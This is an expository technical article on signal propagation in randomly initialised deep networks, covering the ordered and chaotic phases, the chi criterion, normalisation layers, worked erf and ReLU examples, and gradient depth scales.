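# Signal propagation in deep networks: the ordered and chaotic regimes and the effect of normalisation layers

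## Random deep networks, normalisation layers and the infinite-width limit

A deep neural network applies many simple layers in sequence. Each layer has adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, which training changes step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Initialisation sets the starting values of these numbers, in practice at random, so every deep network begins as a random function. Signal propagation theory studies how an input, the small difference between two inputs, and the derivatives used in training change as they pass through the layers of this random function. Differences between inputs shrink towards zero with depth in the ordered phase and grow in the chaotic phase.

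Untrained networks are worth studying because the initial weights can have a dramatic effect on later learning, as Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) observe in *Neural networks*, a review of statistical physics approaches to learning. Hanin (2021) goes further in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, arguing that the statistics of the random network sometimes largely determine what happens during training too. This can occur when a network has far more parameters than training examples, because no single parameter then needs to move much to fit the data.

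### Layers, activation functions and backpropagation

In a fully connected layer every neuron receives the outputs of all neurons in the layer before it. If those outputs are xⱼ, neuron i first computes its pre-activation

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ + bᵢ

where Wᵢⱼ are the weights and bᵢ is the bias. It then passes on φ(zᵢ), where φ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function of one number. With a linear φ the whole stack of layers would collapse into a single linear map. Three choices of φ recur in this field. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The error function, erf, has almost the same shape, and theorists like it because many averages over Gaussian variables then have closed formulas. The rectified linear unit, ReLU, returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both S-shaped functions saturate: far from zero they are nearly flat, so their slope is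 close to 0 there.

The depth L is the number of hidden layers (those between input and output), and the width N is the number of neurons in a layer. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) uses the same definitions.

Training also needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, for instance the mean squared error. Gradient descent subtracts from each parameter a small multiple (the learning rate) of the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter, usually estimated on a small batch of examples. Backpropagation computes these derivatives with the chain rule, from the last layer to the first. If δᵢˡ⁺¹ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pre-activation i in layer l+1, then one layer further back

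δⱼˡ = φ′(zⱼˡ) Σᵢ Wᵢⱼˡ⁺¹ δᵢˡ⁺¹

At each layer, the forward pass multiplies the input by the weights and applies the activation function φ, while the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the transposed weights and the slope of φ. In a hundred-layer network, the gradient goes through about a hundred such multiplications before it reaches the first layer.

### Products of many layer factors

Over 100 layers, a factor only ten per cent away from 1 in each layer changes a signal by four or five orders of magnitude, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003 and 1.1¹⁰⁰ is about 13,800. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes the gradient k layers back from the output as roughly cᵏ, which vanishes as k increases if c is below 1 and explodes if c is above 1.

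When gradients vanish, no single learning rate works for every layer. A rate large enough to train the layers near the input makes those near the output unstable, while a rate that suits the layers near the output leaves those near the input almost unchanged, sometimes exactly unchanged at the computer's numerical precision. The same product also determines how strongly the output depends on what the early layers compute. Hanada notes that when it is tiny, those layers only scramble the input at random, and the network can lose the information the input carried.

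The layer width would also affect c if the weights were not scaled to account for it. A pre-activation is a sum of N terms, and for independent weights with mean zero the variances of the terms add up. If each weight had variance 1 in a layer of 1,000 neurons, a typical pre-activation would be about 32 times (roughly √1,000) as large as a typical input to the layer, and nearly every tanh neuron would saturate. To prevent this, the weights are drawn with variance σw²/N and the biases with variance σb². Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that this scaling keeps the input to each neuron of order one at any width. The weight variance σw² and the bias variance σb² are the settings of the random network.

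The same scaling also keeps the size of gradients from depending on the width N. A derivative across k layers is a sum over about Nᵏ paths, but the paths have random signs and mostly cancel, so their number contributes a factor of only about √N per layer. Each weight contributes a factor of about σw/√N. The width therefore drops out, leaving a factor per layer of σw times a typical slope of φ. The square of this factor is called chi (χ).

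Two widely used initialisation rules come from setting a factor of this kind to 1. In a ReLU network with zero biases, half the pre-activations are negative on average and ReLU sets them to zero, so the mean square of a layer's outputs is half the variance of its pre-activations. Each layer multiplies the variance by ½ · N · Var(W), which is σw²/2, and a deep network multiplies it by the product of these factors. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) calls this product the key to the initialisation design. Setting every factor to 1 gives Var(W) = 2/N, or σw² = 2, which is known as He initialisation. With σw² = 1, a hundred ReLU layers would shrink the variance by a factor of about 10³⁰.

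Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed the older rule in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010). They considered S-shaped functions near zero, where tanh(z) is close to z and its slope is close to 1. Preserving the variance of the forward signal then requires Var(W) = 1/n_in, and preserving the variance of the gradient requires Var(W) = 1/n_out, where n_in is the number of neurons feeding the layer and n_out is the number in the layer. No choice satisfies both when the two widths differ, so they settled on Var(W) = 2/(n_in + n_out). At constant width N, this is 1/N, so σw² = 1.

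Both rules concern only the size of a signal. A network can preserve the size of every signal and still map all inputs to nearly the same point after fifty layers.

### Normalisation layers and residual connections

Initialisation sets only the starting weights, which change during training, whereas a normalisation layer rescales signals inside the network at every training step. In the formulas below, zᵢ(a) is the pre-activation of neuron i for example a. These values can be arranged in a table with one row per example and one column per neuron.

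Batch normalisation works down the columns:

ẑᵢ(a) = γᵢ (zᵢ(a) − mᵢ) / √(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ

Here mᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of neuron i over the batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale γᵢ and the shift βᵢ are learned, and usually start at 1 and 0. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the method in *Batch Normalization* and applied it immediately before the activation function. Subtracting the mean cancels the layer's bias, so they replaced the bias with βᵢ. Their image classifier matched the original model's accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. They attributed the gain to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. Hanada describes this explanation as still debated; one rival account is that normalisation makes the loss a smoother function of the parameters.

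During training, batch normalisation makes the output for one example depend on the other examples in its batch. At test time the network uses averages stored during training instead.

Layer normalisation works along the rows:

ẑᵢ(a) = γᵢ (zᵢ(a) − m(a)) / √v(a) + βᵢ

Layer normalisation computes the mean m(a) and variance v(a) over the N neurons of the layer, separately for each example. Ba, Kiros and Hinton designed it for cases where batch statistics are awkward to use, such as recurrent networks reading sequences of varying length (*Layer Normalization*, 2016). It performs the same computation in training and at inference, and it works with a batch of one. Multiplying a single example by a constant leaves the output of a layer-normalised network unchanged. Batch normalisation lacks this property because it removes only a change of scale common to the whole batch.

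RMSNorm keeps the rescaling and omits the centring:

ẑᵢ(a) = γᵢ zᵢ(a) / √r(a), with r(a) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ(a)²

The average again runs over the neurons of the layer for one example. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, hypothesised that layer normalisation succeeds because of the rescaling alone. Their experiments on translation, image classification and other tasks support this, since RMSNorm gave results comparable to those of layer normalisation. It also cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. The two methods are identical when the mean over the layer is zero.

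A residual connection involves no average. It adds a layer's (or a block of layers') input x to its output f(x):

x_new = x + f(x)

In one dimension, the derivative of x + f(x) is 1 + f′(x), so a gradient can travel back along the shortcut even where f′ is almost zero. The addition requires x and f(x) to have the same width. If they don't, a matrix on the shortcut has to convert x to the width of f(x).

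### The infinite-width limit

A network with a hundred layers of a thousand neurons has about a hundred million random weights, but its wide layers make its behaviour simple to describe. Each pre-activation is a sum of many small independent contributions.

Hanin's proof begins with the previous layer held fixed. The pre-activation of neuron i is then a sum of N independent terms plus a Gaussian bias, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian when N is large. Different neurons in the same layer use separately drawn weights, so they are independent given the previous layer.

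The previous layer is itself random, however, and all neurons of the next layer share it. For a single input, the variance of each of them is

σb² + (σw²/N) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the previous layer. If that layer happens to have unusually large values, the variance goes up for every neuron of the next layer at once, and this common cause makes the neurons dependent. The sum, divided by N, is an average over the layer. By the law of large numbers it settles at its expected value as N grows, the shared randomness disappears, and the neurons become independent. Radford Neal, who derived the Gaussian limit for one hidden layer in the 1990s, missed this step: according to Hanin, his thesis wrongly treats the outputs as independent at finite width.

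In deeper networks the terms of the average are slightly dependent, and most of the proof shows that this dependence is too weak to affect the limit. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, had already proved the result for Gaussian weights with all layers widening together. Hanin extended it to any weight distribution with mean zero, the prescribed variance and finite higher moments. Beyond the first layer, the limit therefore depends on the weight distribution only through its variance.

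A Gaussian distribution with mean zero is fully specified by its covariances. For two inputs a and b, these follow a recursion from layer to layer:

Kˡ⁺¹(a,b) = σb² + σw² E[φ(u) φ(v)]

where u and v are Gaussian variables with mean zero and the covariances that layer l assigns to a and b. This is the mean-field theory of the network: a Gaussian expectation replaces the average over a layer's actual neurons. Taking a and b to be the same input gives the signal size q, the mean square of the pre-activations. Dividing K(a,b) by the square root of the product of the two signal sizes gives the correlation c, which is the cosine similarity of the two inputs' pre-activations. So two signal sizes and one correlation per layer stand in for millions of weights. For ReLU the expectation is easy to compute when both inputs are the same, and the signal size becomes σb² + σw² q/2 in the next layer. With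 zero bias variance and σw² = 2 it stays constant, which is He's rule again.

The expectation is over random draws of the weights, with the inputs held fixed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) notes that nearly all of this literature uses this setup, and studies the reverse case, where the weights are fixed and the inputs are random. The theory still partly describes an individual network, because in a wide layer the average over neurons is close to the average over draws of the weights. Poole and colleagues simulated individual tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, and the signal sizes matched the predictions well. Matthews and colleagues compared Bayesian neural networks of finite width with the corresponding Gaussian processes on six datasets and found close agreement on five, though the computation needed for accurate sampling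 limited them to small problems. The theorems fix the depth and then let the width grow, so they don't cover the case where depth and width are comparable.

Layer normalisation and RMSNorm become the same operation in this limit when applied to pre-activations. Each pre-activation has mean zero, so the average over a very wide layer is also zero, and both methods divide by √q. The equivalence fails when the normalisation layer comes after a ReLU, because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. Batch normalisation does not simplify in this way because it makes each example's output depend on the other examples in the batch, so analysing it requires tracking the covariances of the whole batch at once.

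### From recurrent to feedforward networks

The method is older than deep learning. Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers developed it in *Chaos in Random Neural Networks* (1988) for recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another so that the state evolves in time. They studied networks of N neurons with random connections of variance proportional to 1/N, and found a sharp transition in the limit of large N. Activity dies away when the connections are weak, but above a critical strength it fluctuates chaotically and two almost identical starting states drift apart. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) studies this transition with connection strengths drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values, instead of a Gaussian.

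Poole and colleagues applied the analysis to feedforward networks, treating the layer number as time. Unlike a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, a feedforward network has freshly drawn weights in each layer. It also has finitely many layers, which is why their title refers to "transient chaos". They studied expressivity, asking why deep networks can represent functions that shallow ones cannot represent efficiently. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) then used the same equations to study how deep a network can be and still train. In both papers the boundary between order and chaos is a curve in the plane of the two initialisation settings, σw² and σb².

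## How signals travel forward: the chi criterion and the two phases

The boundary between order and chaos comes from two recursions, one for the signal size of a single input and one for the correlation between two inputs. Both are special cases of the covariance recursion for infinitely wide networks.

### The variance map

When the two inputs are the same, the covariance recursion becomes the variance map:

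q_new = F(q) = σw² E[φ(√q ζ)²] + σb²

where ζ is a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. A steady signal size q* is a solution of q* = F(q*).

For tanh, a small q grows or shrinks by a factor of about σw² per layer, because tanh(z) is close to z near zero. Far from zero tanh saturates, so F(q) never exceeds σw² + σb². Without biases, every layer shrinks the signal if σw² is below 1, and q* = 0. If σw² is above 1, zero is an unstable fixed point, and the signal settles at a positive value where saturation offsets the growth from the weights. With any positive bias variance, there is a single positive q*, because every layer adds new biases. Poole and colleagues found that q usually comes close to q* within about four layers, whatever its starting value.

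Deep layers of a tanh network therefore carry almost no information about the length of the input vector. Only the angle between two inputs still distinguishes them there.

### The correlation map and its slope

Suppose that the signal sizes of two inputs have both settled at q*. Dividing the covariance recursion by q* gives the correlation map:

c_new = f(c) = (σw² E[φ(u) φ(v)] + σb²) / q*

Here u and v are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variance q* and correlation c. If c = 1 then u = v, the numerator becomes F(q*) = q*, and f(1) = 1. Identical inputs stay identical, as they must in a deterministic network. We still need to determine what happens to nearly identical inputs.

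The two inputs pass through the same weights and biases. The bias cancels when one subtracts their pre-activations, which leaves a mean squared distance per neuron of

d²_new = σw² E[(φ(u) − φ(v))²]

For a small difference, φ(u) − φ(v) is approximately φ′(u)(u − v). Because u and v have the same variance, the correlation between u and u − v is √((1 − c)/2), which tends to zero as c approaches 1. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are independent, so the expectation splits into a product:

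d²_new ≈ σw² E[φ′(u)²] · E[(u − v)²] = χ d²

with

χ = σw² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

The quantity χ is the squared factor per layer from the earlier path-counting argument, with the "typical slope" now defined exactly as the root mean square of φ′ over a Gaussian of variance q*. Expanding the square gives d² = 2q*(1 − c), so one layer also multiplies a small 1 − c by χ. The slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is therefore χ.

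Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, obtains the slope at every c from Price's theorem, an identity for differentiating a Gaussian expectation with respect to a correlation. The slope is f′(c) = σw² E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], which reduces to χ when u and v coincide. The theorem also gives the second derivative, f″(c) = σw² q* E[φ″(u) φ″(v)]. For c between 0 and 1, u and v share a Gaussian part and are independent and identically distributed given that part, so f″(c) is never negative and the map bends upwards.

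If χ is at most 1 and φ is nonlinear, the slope of f is below 1 everywhere to the left of c = 1. The curve lies above the diagonal c_new = c there, so every layer raises the correlation and all pairs of inputs converge to c* = 1. If χ exceeds 1, the curve dips below the diagonal just to the left of c = 1, so nearby inputs move apart. Since f(0) cannot be negative, the curve must meet the diagonal again, and because it bends upwards it does so only once. The slope at this crossing is below 1, so the crossing is a stable fixed point. It is the steady correlation c* of the chaotic phase, and every pair with a starting correlation strictly between 0 and 1 converges to it.

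A disturbance of the signal size dies out at a different rate, set by the slope of the variance map at q*, which Schoenholz and colleagues showed is χ + σw² E[φ φ″]. For tanh the second term is negative because φ″ has the opposite sign to φ. So even where χ = 1 and small differences between inputs persist, the signal size settles exponentially fast. In the tanh simulations of Poole and colleagues, correlations typically took about 20 layers to approach c*, compared with four for the signal size.

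Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, call the two slopes the parallel and the perpendicular susceptibility. A parallel disturbance changes the length of the vector of pre-activations, and a perpendicular one changes its direction. They call a network critical when both susceptibilities equal 1. For tanh, this happens only at q* = 0, where the signal has died away; elsewhere on the edge of chaos, only the perpendicular susceptibility, χ, equals 1. *Dropout Universality* (2026) likewise associates the edge of chaos with correlations rather than signal size, except in special cases.

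### The phase diagram for tanh

In a plot with the weight variance σw² on the horizontal axis and the bias variance σb² on the vertical axis, the line χ = 1 for tanh starts at (1, 0) and runs up and to the right. The ordered phase lies above and to the left of this line, and the chaotic phase lies below and to the right.

The bias variance affects χ only through q*. Larger biases push more neurons into the flat parts of tanh, where φ′ is small, so χ falls. They also make the pre-activations of two inputs more alike, because both inputs receive the same bias. Larger weights strengthen the effect of the nonlinearity, which makes the pre-activations less alike.

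Each point of the line has its own steady signal size. Caesar solves χ = 1 and q* = F(q*) together for the two initialisation settings:

σw² = 1 / E[φ′²],  σb² = q* − E[φ²] / E[φ′²]

with both expectations taken at variance q*. Raising q* from zero traces the line. For tanh and small q*, the weight variance grows as 1 + 2q* and the bias variance only as (4/3)q*³, so the line begins almost flat against the horizontal axis. At a weight variance of 1.1, a bias variance of the order of 0.0001 is enough to put the network on the edge. Further along the line the trade-off is less extreme: at σb² = 0.09 the edge is at σw² = 1.95.

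One can also fix the bias variance and look for the matching weight variance. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) give an algorithm for this in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*. It replaces q by σb² + E[φ²]/E[φ′²] until q stops changing, and then sets σw² = 1/E[φ′²]. They prove that for tanh and similar bounded functions, a matching weight variance exists for every bias variance.

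As the weight variance increases at a fixed positive bias variance, c* stays at 1 up to the critical line and then falls. At very large weights it comes close to 0, and the network makes all inputs nearly orthogonal. Poole and colleagues describe c* as reaching 0 in this region, but for an odd function such as tanh this requires zero bias variance, because E[φ(u) φ(v)] vanishes at c = 0 and leaves f(0) = σb²/q*.

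Distances grow in the chaotic phase, but once two inputs are well separated, the saturation of tanh keeps their squared distance from exceeding its steady value of 2q*(1 − c*). Gabrié and colleagues describe this as amplifying small differences and then folding them. The folding brings distant inputs back near each other while close ones move apart.

Hayou and colleagues plotted the outputs of random 20-layer networks, 300 neurons wide, over a square of two-dimensional inputs. The output was almost constant in the ordered phase, while a tanh network in the chaotic phase produced an erratic surface. At infinite width and depth, that surface is discontinuous everywhere, because any two distinct inputs end with correlation c*, however close they started.

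### A worked example with the error function

With φ = erf every step has a closed formula. The slope is φ′(z) = (2/√π) exp(−z²), so E[φ′²] is (4/π) times a standard Gaussian integral:

E[φ′²] = (4/π) / √(1 + 4q)

For the product of two outputs, let k be the covariance of u and v. By Price's theorem, the derivative of E[φ(u) φ(v)] with respect to k is E[φ′(u) φ′(v)], which equals (4/π)/√((1 + 2q)² − 4k²). Integrating from k = 0, where the expectation is zero because erf is odd, gives

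E[φ(u) φ(v)] = (2/π) arcsin(2k / (1 + 2q))

Setting k = q gives E[φ²] = (2/π) arcsin(2q/(1 + 2q)).

At q = 0.5 the argument of the arcsine is ½ and its value is π/6, so E[φ²] = 1/3, while E[φ′²] = 0.735. A network with these averages has the steady signal size 0.5 whenever σw²/3 + σb² = 0.5. Three settings that satisfy this condition fall on different sides of the boundary:

- (σw², σb²) = (1.2, 0.1) gives χ = 1.2 × 0.735 = 0.882, in the ordered phase.
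- (1.360, 0.047) gives χ = 1, on the edge of chaos.
- (1.5, 0) gives χ = 1.103, in the chaotic phase.

We therefore cannot distinguish the three networks by signal size. The size also settles quickly in all of them, because the slope of the variance map at q* is 0.44, 0.50 and 0.55 respectively. At (1.2, 0.1), an input starting at q = 1 has signal sizes of 0.66, 0.56, 0.53 and 0.51 in the next four layers.

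The correlation map at q* = 0.5 is

c_new = (4σw²/π) arcsin(c/2) + 2σb²

and at (1.5, 0) it becomes c_new = (6/π) arcsin(c/2). Starting from two inputs with correlation 0.9, repeated use of the map gives these values:

| Layers passed | (1.2, 0.1), χ = 0.882 | (1.360, 0.047), χ = 1 | (1.5, 0), χ = 1.103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.882 |
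| 3 | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.873 |
| 4 | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.950 | 0.907 | 0.851 |
| 20 | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.622 |

Because q* = 0.5, the squared distance per neuron is 1 − c. Each layer of the ordered network multiplies this squared distance by about 0.87, which halves it in five layers. The factor approaches χ as the inputs merge. Even very different inputs merge, and two orthogonal ones have correlations of 0.20, 0.35, 0.47, 0.56 and 0.64 after layers one to five.

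On the edge between the two phases, the correlation still rises towards 1. The slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is exactly 1 there, so the rise comes only from the map's curvature and is slower than exponential.

In the chaotic network the inputs separate, but only slightly at first. The exponential growth is clearest for inputs that start closer together. When c starts at 0.99, the distance 1 − c grows from 0.0100 to 0.0110, 0.0121, 0.0133, 0.0147 and 0.0161 over five layers, which is close to ten per cent per layer. This network has no biases, so f(0) = 0 and the correlation eventually decays to c* = 0. The decay is slow because the slope of the map at zero is 3/π, or about 0.955.

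### ReLU and its single critical point

Schoenholz and colleagues excluded ReLU from their framework because an unbounded activation function can leave the variance map without a steady value. But χ is simple to compute for ReLU, whose slope is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones. E[φ′²] is therefore ½ at any signal size, and χ = σw²/2. As before, the variance map is F(q) = σw² q/2 + σb².

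Below σw² = 2, the signal settles at q* = σb²/(1 − σw²/2) and the network is in the ordered phase. Above σw² = 2, the signal grows exponentially with depth. At exactly σw² = 2 with positive bias variance, each layer adds σb², so the signal grows linearly. The only critical setting with a bounded signal is (σw², σb²) = (2, 0), where F(q) = q, so any signal size stays constant with depth.

For ReLU, the critical line seen with tanh reduces to a single point, which is He initialisation. As Hayou and colleagues remark, the argument for that rule did not examine correlations, and a constant signal size and χ = 1 select the same setting only for functions like ReLU that are linear on each side of zero. They call the point a weak edge of chaos because each input keeps the size it had in the first layer, so the signal has no common limit q*.

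In a ReLU network, the distance between nearby inputs can grow without their correlation falling, whereas in a tanh network the two happen together. When the signal size changes from layer to layer, the slope of the correlation map at c = 1 is χ q/q_new instead of χ. In a ReLU network without biases, χ and q_new/q both equal σw²/2, so the slope is 1 at every weight variance. With σw² = 3, for example, each layer multiplies both the signal size and the squared distance between nearby inputs by 1.5, but the angle between the inputs changes with depth as it does at σw² = 2. Correlations in such a network tend to 1 even when χ is above 1, while in a chaotic tanh network they tend to a value c* < 1.

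Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks*, derive the correlation map at the critical point, which Cho and Saul had first obtained in 2009:

f(c) = (1/π)(c arcsin c + √(1 − c²)) + c/2

On the edge of chaos, one ReLU layer raises a correlation of 0.9 to 0.910, whereas one erf layer with q* = 0.5 raises it to 0.902.

Other activation functions need their own check on the signal size. Caesar finds that for GELU and SiLU (also called Swish), which are smooth relatives of ReLU, the steady signal is unstable on part of the critical line. For GELU, this part extends up to a q* of about 3.6. A deep network that starts there can drift to much larger signals, at which it behaves like a ReLU network. Functions that are nonzero at zero, such as the logistic sigmoid, have no usable critical point. Their constant part acts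 like a bias shared by all inputs, so the formula for the critical line would require a negative bias variance.

### Curvature and expressivity in the chaotic phase

Poole and colleagues used χ to study how complicated a function a random deep network computes. They fed it a whole curve of inputs, a circle, and followed the shape of the curve through the layers. At each point, let g be the squared speed of the curve per neuron, which determines its length, and let κ be its curvature, the inverse radius of the circle that fits it best there, scaled so that the width drops out. For a circle that starts at the steady signal size, they derived

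g_new = χ g

κ²_new = κ²/χ + 3χ₂/χ²,  with χ₂ = σw² E[φ″(√q* ζ)²]

Stretching alone flattens a curve, just as a circle's curvature falls when the circle grows, and the term κ²/χ represents this effect. The other term is the new curvature that the bend in the activation function adds at every layer. In the chaotic phase the two effects balance, so κ approaches a constant while the length keeps growing exponentially, and the curve keeps turning as it gets longer.

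The amount of turning follows from multiplying the two recursions:

κ²g_new = κ²g + 3(χ₂/χ) g

where the left-hand side is the product of the two new values. The total angle through which the tangent rotates along the curve is 2π√(κ²g), and it starts at 2π, one full turn. For erf at q* = 0.5 the ratio χ₂/χ is 2/3, so the three networks of the worked example are easy to compare. After 100 further layers the ordered network has shrunk the circle to about 0.2 per cent of its length and wound it about 3 times. The critical network has kept its length and wound it 10 times. The chaotic one has made it about 130 times as long and wound it about 410 times. The width of the network appears nowhere in these recursions: the growth is exponential in depth alone.

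Simulations of tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed with the predicted length and curvature.

For comparison, Poole and colleagues proved an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose φ is non-decreasing with outputs in a range of length R, and the input curve's projection onto any line reverses direction at most s times. Then the curve's image in the hidden layer has length at most N(1 + s)R, whatever the weights. Each neuron's output depends only on the curve's projection onto one line, so it changes by at most R between reversals, and summing over the N neurons gives the bound. In the normalised units used for the deep network, the length grows at most with the square root of the width. To match the length reached by a chaotic deep network, a network with one hidden layer would need a width exponential in the deep network's depth.

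The referee reports published with the paper at NIPS 2016 include a counterexample to the theorem as first submitted. Neither coordinate of the curve (−2t, 2t + sin t) ever reverses, but a single neuron that adds them receives sin t and oscillates for as long as the curve continues, well past the claimed bound. The published theorem counts reversals along every direction, and the referee accepted this correction.

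The theorem limits the length of the curve inside the hidden layer, but it does not directly limit the functions that an output layer can build from that curve. Poole and colleagues studied those functions experimentally, using linear regression on the activity of random networks to fit waves of increasing frequency along the circle. Deep chaotic networks could reproduce high frequencies, but a network with one hidden layer could not, and widening it to 10,000 neurons did not reduce the error at those frequencies.

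They also traced decision boundaries back from the output to the input. A linear classifier on the last layer has a flat decision boundary there, but the corresponding boundary among the inputs is curved. In their simulations, some of its principal curvatures (the curvatures along its most strongly bent directions) grew exponentially with depth. They had only numerical evidence for this, without a recursion like the one for the circle. A related calculation shows that in the chaotic phase, a small change to the weights of an early layer also produces a very different function at the output.

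Another referee doubted that any of this matters in practice, since a classifier's output should hardly change when its input is slightly perturbed. The objection applies even to mildly chaotic networks. In the erf network with χ = 1.103, two inputs with correlation 0.99 have a correlation of 0.90 after 25 layers, but only about 0.06 after 100. A random network of that depth maps a picture and a slightly noisy copy of it to almost uncorrelated activations, and training would have to undo this before the network could generalise from one to the other.

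## How gradients travel back, and how deep a network can be trained

In a wide random network, each layer multiplies the mean squared gradient by a factor χ on the backward pass. On the forward pass, it multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by the same factor. Gradients therefore vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

### The backward recursion

Let δⱼˡ again be the derivative of the loss with respect to pre-activation j of layer l. Squaring the backpropagation formula gives

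(δⱼˡ)² = φ′(zⱼˡ)² Σᵢ Σₖ Wᵢⱼˡ⁺¹ Wₖⱼˡ⁺¹ δᵢˡ⁺¹ δₖˡ⁺¹

Suppose that the weights in this formula are independent of everything else in it. The terms with i ≠ k then average to zero, because the weights have mean zero, and each of the N terms with i = k contributes a factor σw²/N. Once the signal size has settled at q*, this leaves

E[(δˡ)²] = σw² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²] · E[(δˡ⁺¹)²] = χ E[(δˡ⁺¹)²]

which is the recursion that Schoenholz and colleagues derived. If neighbouring layers differ in width, the right-hand side gains a factor equal to the width of layer l+1 divided by that of layer l.

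Gradient descent uses the derivative with respect to each weight, which is δᵢˡ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹) for a weight Wᵢⱼ of layer l. Once the signal size has settled, the mean square of φ is the same in every layer, so squared weight gradients also change by a factor of χ per layer.

The forward and backward factors agree because both passes use the same matrix of derivatives. The forward pass multiplies a small change in the input by this matrix, and the backward pass multiplies a gradient by its transpose. For a vector in a random direction, the expected change in squared length depends only on the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is the same for the transpose.

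In the erf networks of the worked example, going back 50 layers multiplies the squared gradient by about 0.002 in the ordered network (χ = 0.882) and by about 130 in the chaotic one (χ = 1.103). The gradient itself shrinks 23-fold in the ordered network and grows more than 11-fold in the chaotic one.

### The independence assumption

Schoenholz and colleagues treated the weights that carry the gradient backward as independent of those used in the forward pass, an approximation that later papers call the gradient independence assumption. The assumption is false because backpropagation reuses the forward weights, and the slopes φ′(z) in later layers depend on them. Schoenholz and colleagues compared the approximation to feedback alignment, a training method that sends errors back through separate random weights.

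Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, proved that the assumption gives the correct infinite-width result for fully connected networks under two conditions. The derivative of the activation function must not grow faster than a polynomial, and the output-layer weights must have mean zero and be independent of all other weights. The same paper gives the correct equations for many other architectures, including convolutional and residual ones, but not for those with batch normalisation.

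The assumption concerns the hidden layers, but it requires a condition on the output layer because a hidden weight matrix can interact with its own transpose only along a path that runs through the output weights (Yang, 2020, *Tensor Programs II*). If these weights are independent with mean zero, the interaction averages out. The interaction does not average out when the output is the average of the last layer's neurons, and the assumption can then give wrong answers. The same paper extends the result to batch and layer normalisation. Like the theorems on the Gaussian limit, these results hold only at a fixed depth.

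Two exact calculations show that reusing the forward weights in the backward pass has little effect on the rate at which gradients grow or shrink. The first, in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), uses a linear network, where χ = σw². The loss is the squared size of the last layer, so the gradient depends on that layer's weights from the start. With σw² = 0.5, this dependence raises the squared gradient by a factor that climbs from 1 at the last layer to nearly 2 a few layers further back. The factor then stays constant, so the squared gradient is multiplied by χ per layer, as the simple recursion predicts.

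For ReLU networks with zero biases, the average rate also holds at finite width. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) derives that, in networks with a single output, the expected squared gradient with respect to all biases of a layer k steps back from the output is exactly (σw²/2)ᵏ, or χᵏ. Individual networks vary around this average, and the variation grows with the ratio of depth to width.

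### Three depth scales

A quantity that changes by a constant factor r per layer changes by a factor of e over 1/|ln r| layers. Schoenholz and colleagues used this to define three depth scales:

- ξq = 1/|ln(χ + σw² E[φ φ″])|, for the approach of the signal size to q*
- ξc = 1/|ln f′(c*)|, for the approach of the correlation to c*, where f′(c*) is the slope of the correlation map there
- ξ∇ = 1/|ln χ|, for the growth or decay of squared gradients

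For the three erf networks, all with q* = 0.5, the values are:

| (σw², σb²) | (1.2, 0.1) | (1.360, 0.047) | (1.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ | 0.882 | 1 | 1.103 |
| ξq | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ξc | 8.0 | infinite | 21.7 |
| ξ∇ | 8.0 | infinite | 10.2 |
| Squared gradient after 50 layers | × 0.002 | × 1 | × 130 |

In the ordered phase, c* is 1 and the correlation map has slope χ there, so ξc and ξ∇ are equal. In the chaotic phase they differ, because ξc depends on the slope at c*, which is below 1, while ξ∇ depends on the slope at c = 1, which is above 1. As χ falls towards 1, c* rises to 1 and both slopes approach 1, so both ξc and ξ∇ grow without bound at the boundary between the phases. The scale ξq stays finite there because the slope of the variance map in these networks is still below 1.

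An infinite depth scale rules out exponential change but not slower change. At the corner of the tanh phase diagram, (σw², σb²) = (1, 0), the signal size decays roughly as 1/(2l) after l layers. The factor for squared gradients at layer l is then about 1 − 1/l, and the product of these factors over L layers falls in proportion to 1/L. Doubling the depth therefore only halves the squared gradient, which is mild compared with the exponential losses elsewhere in the diagram. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) proved that this kind of power-law decay occurs for a broad class of bounded activation functions, and found that random orthogonal weight matrices do not prevent it.

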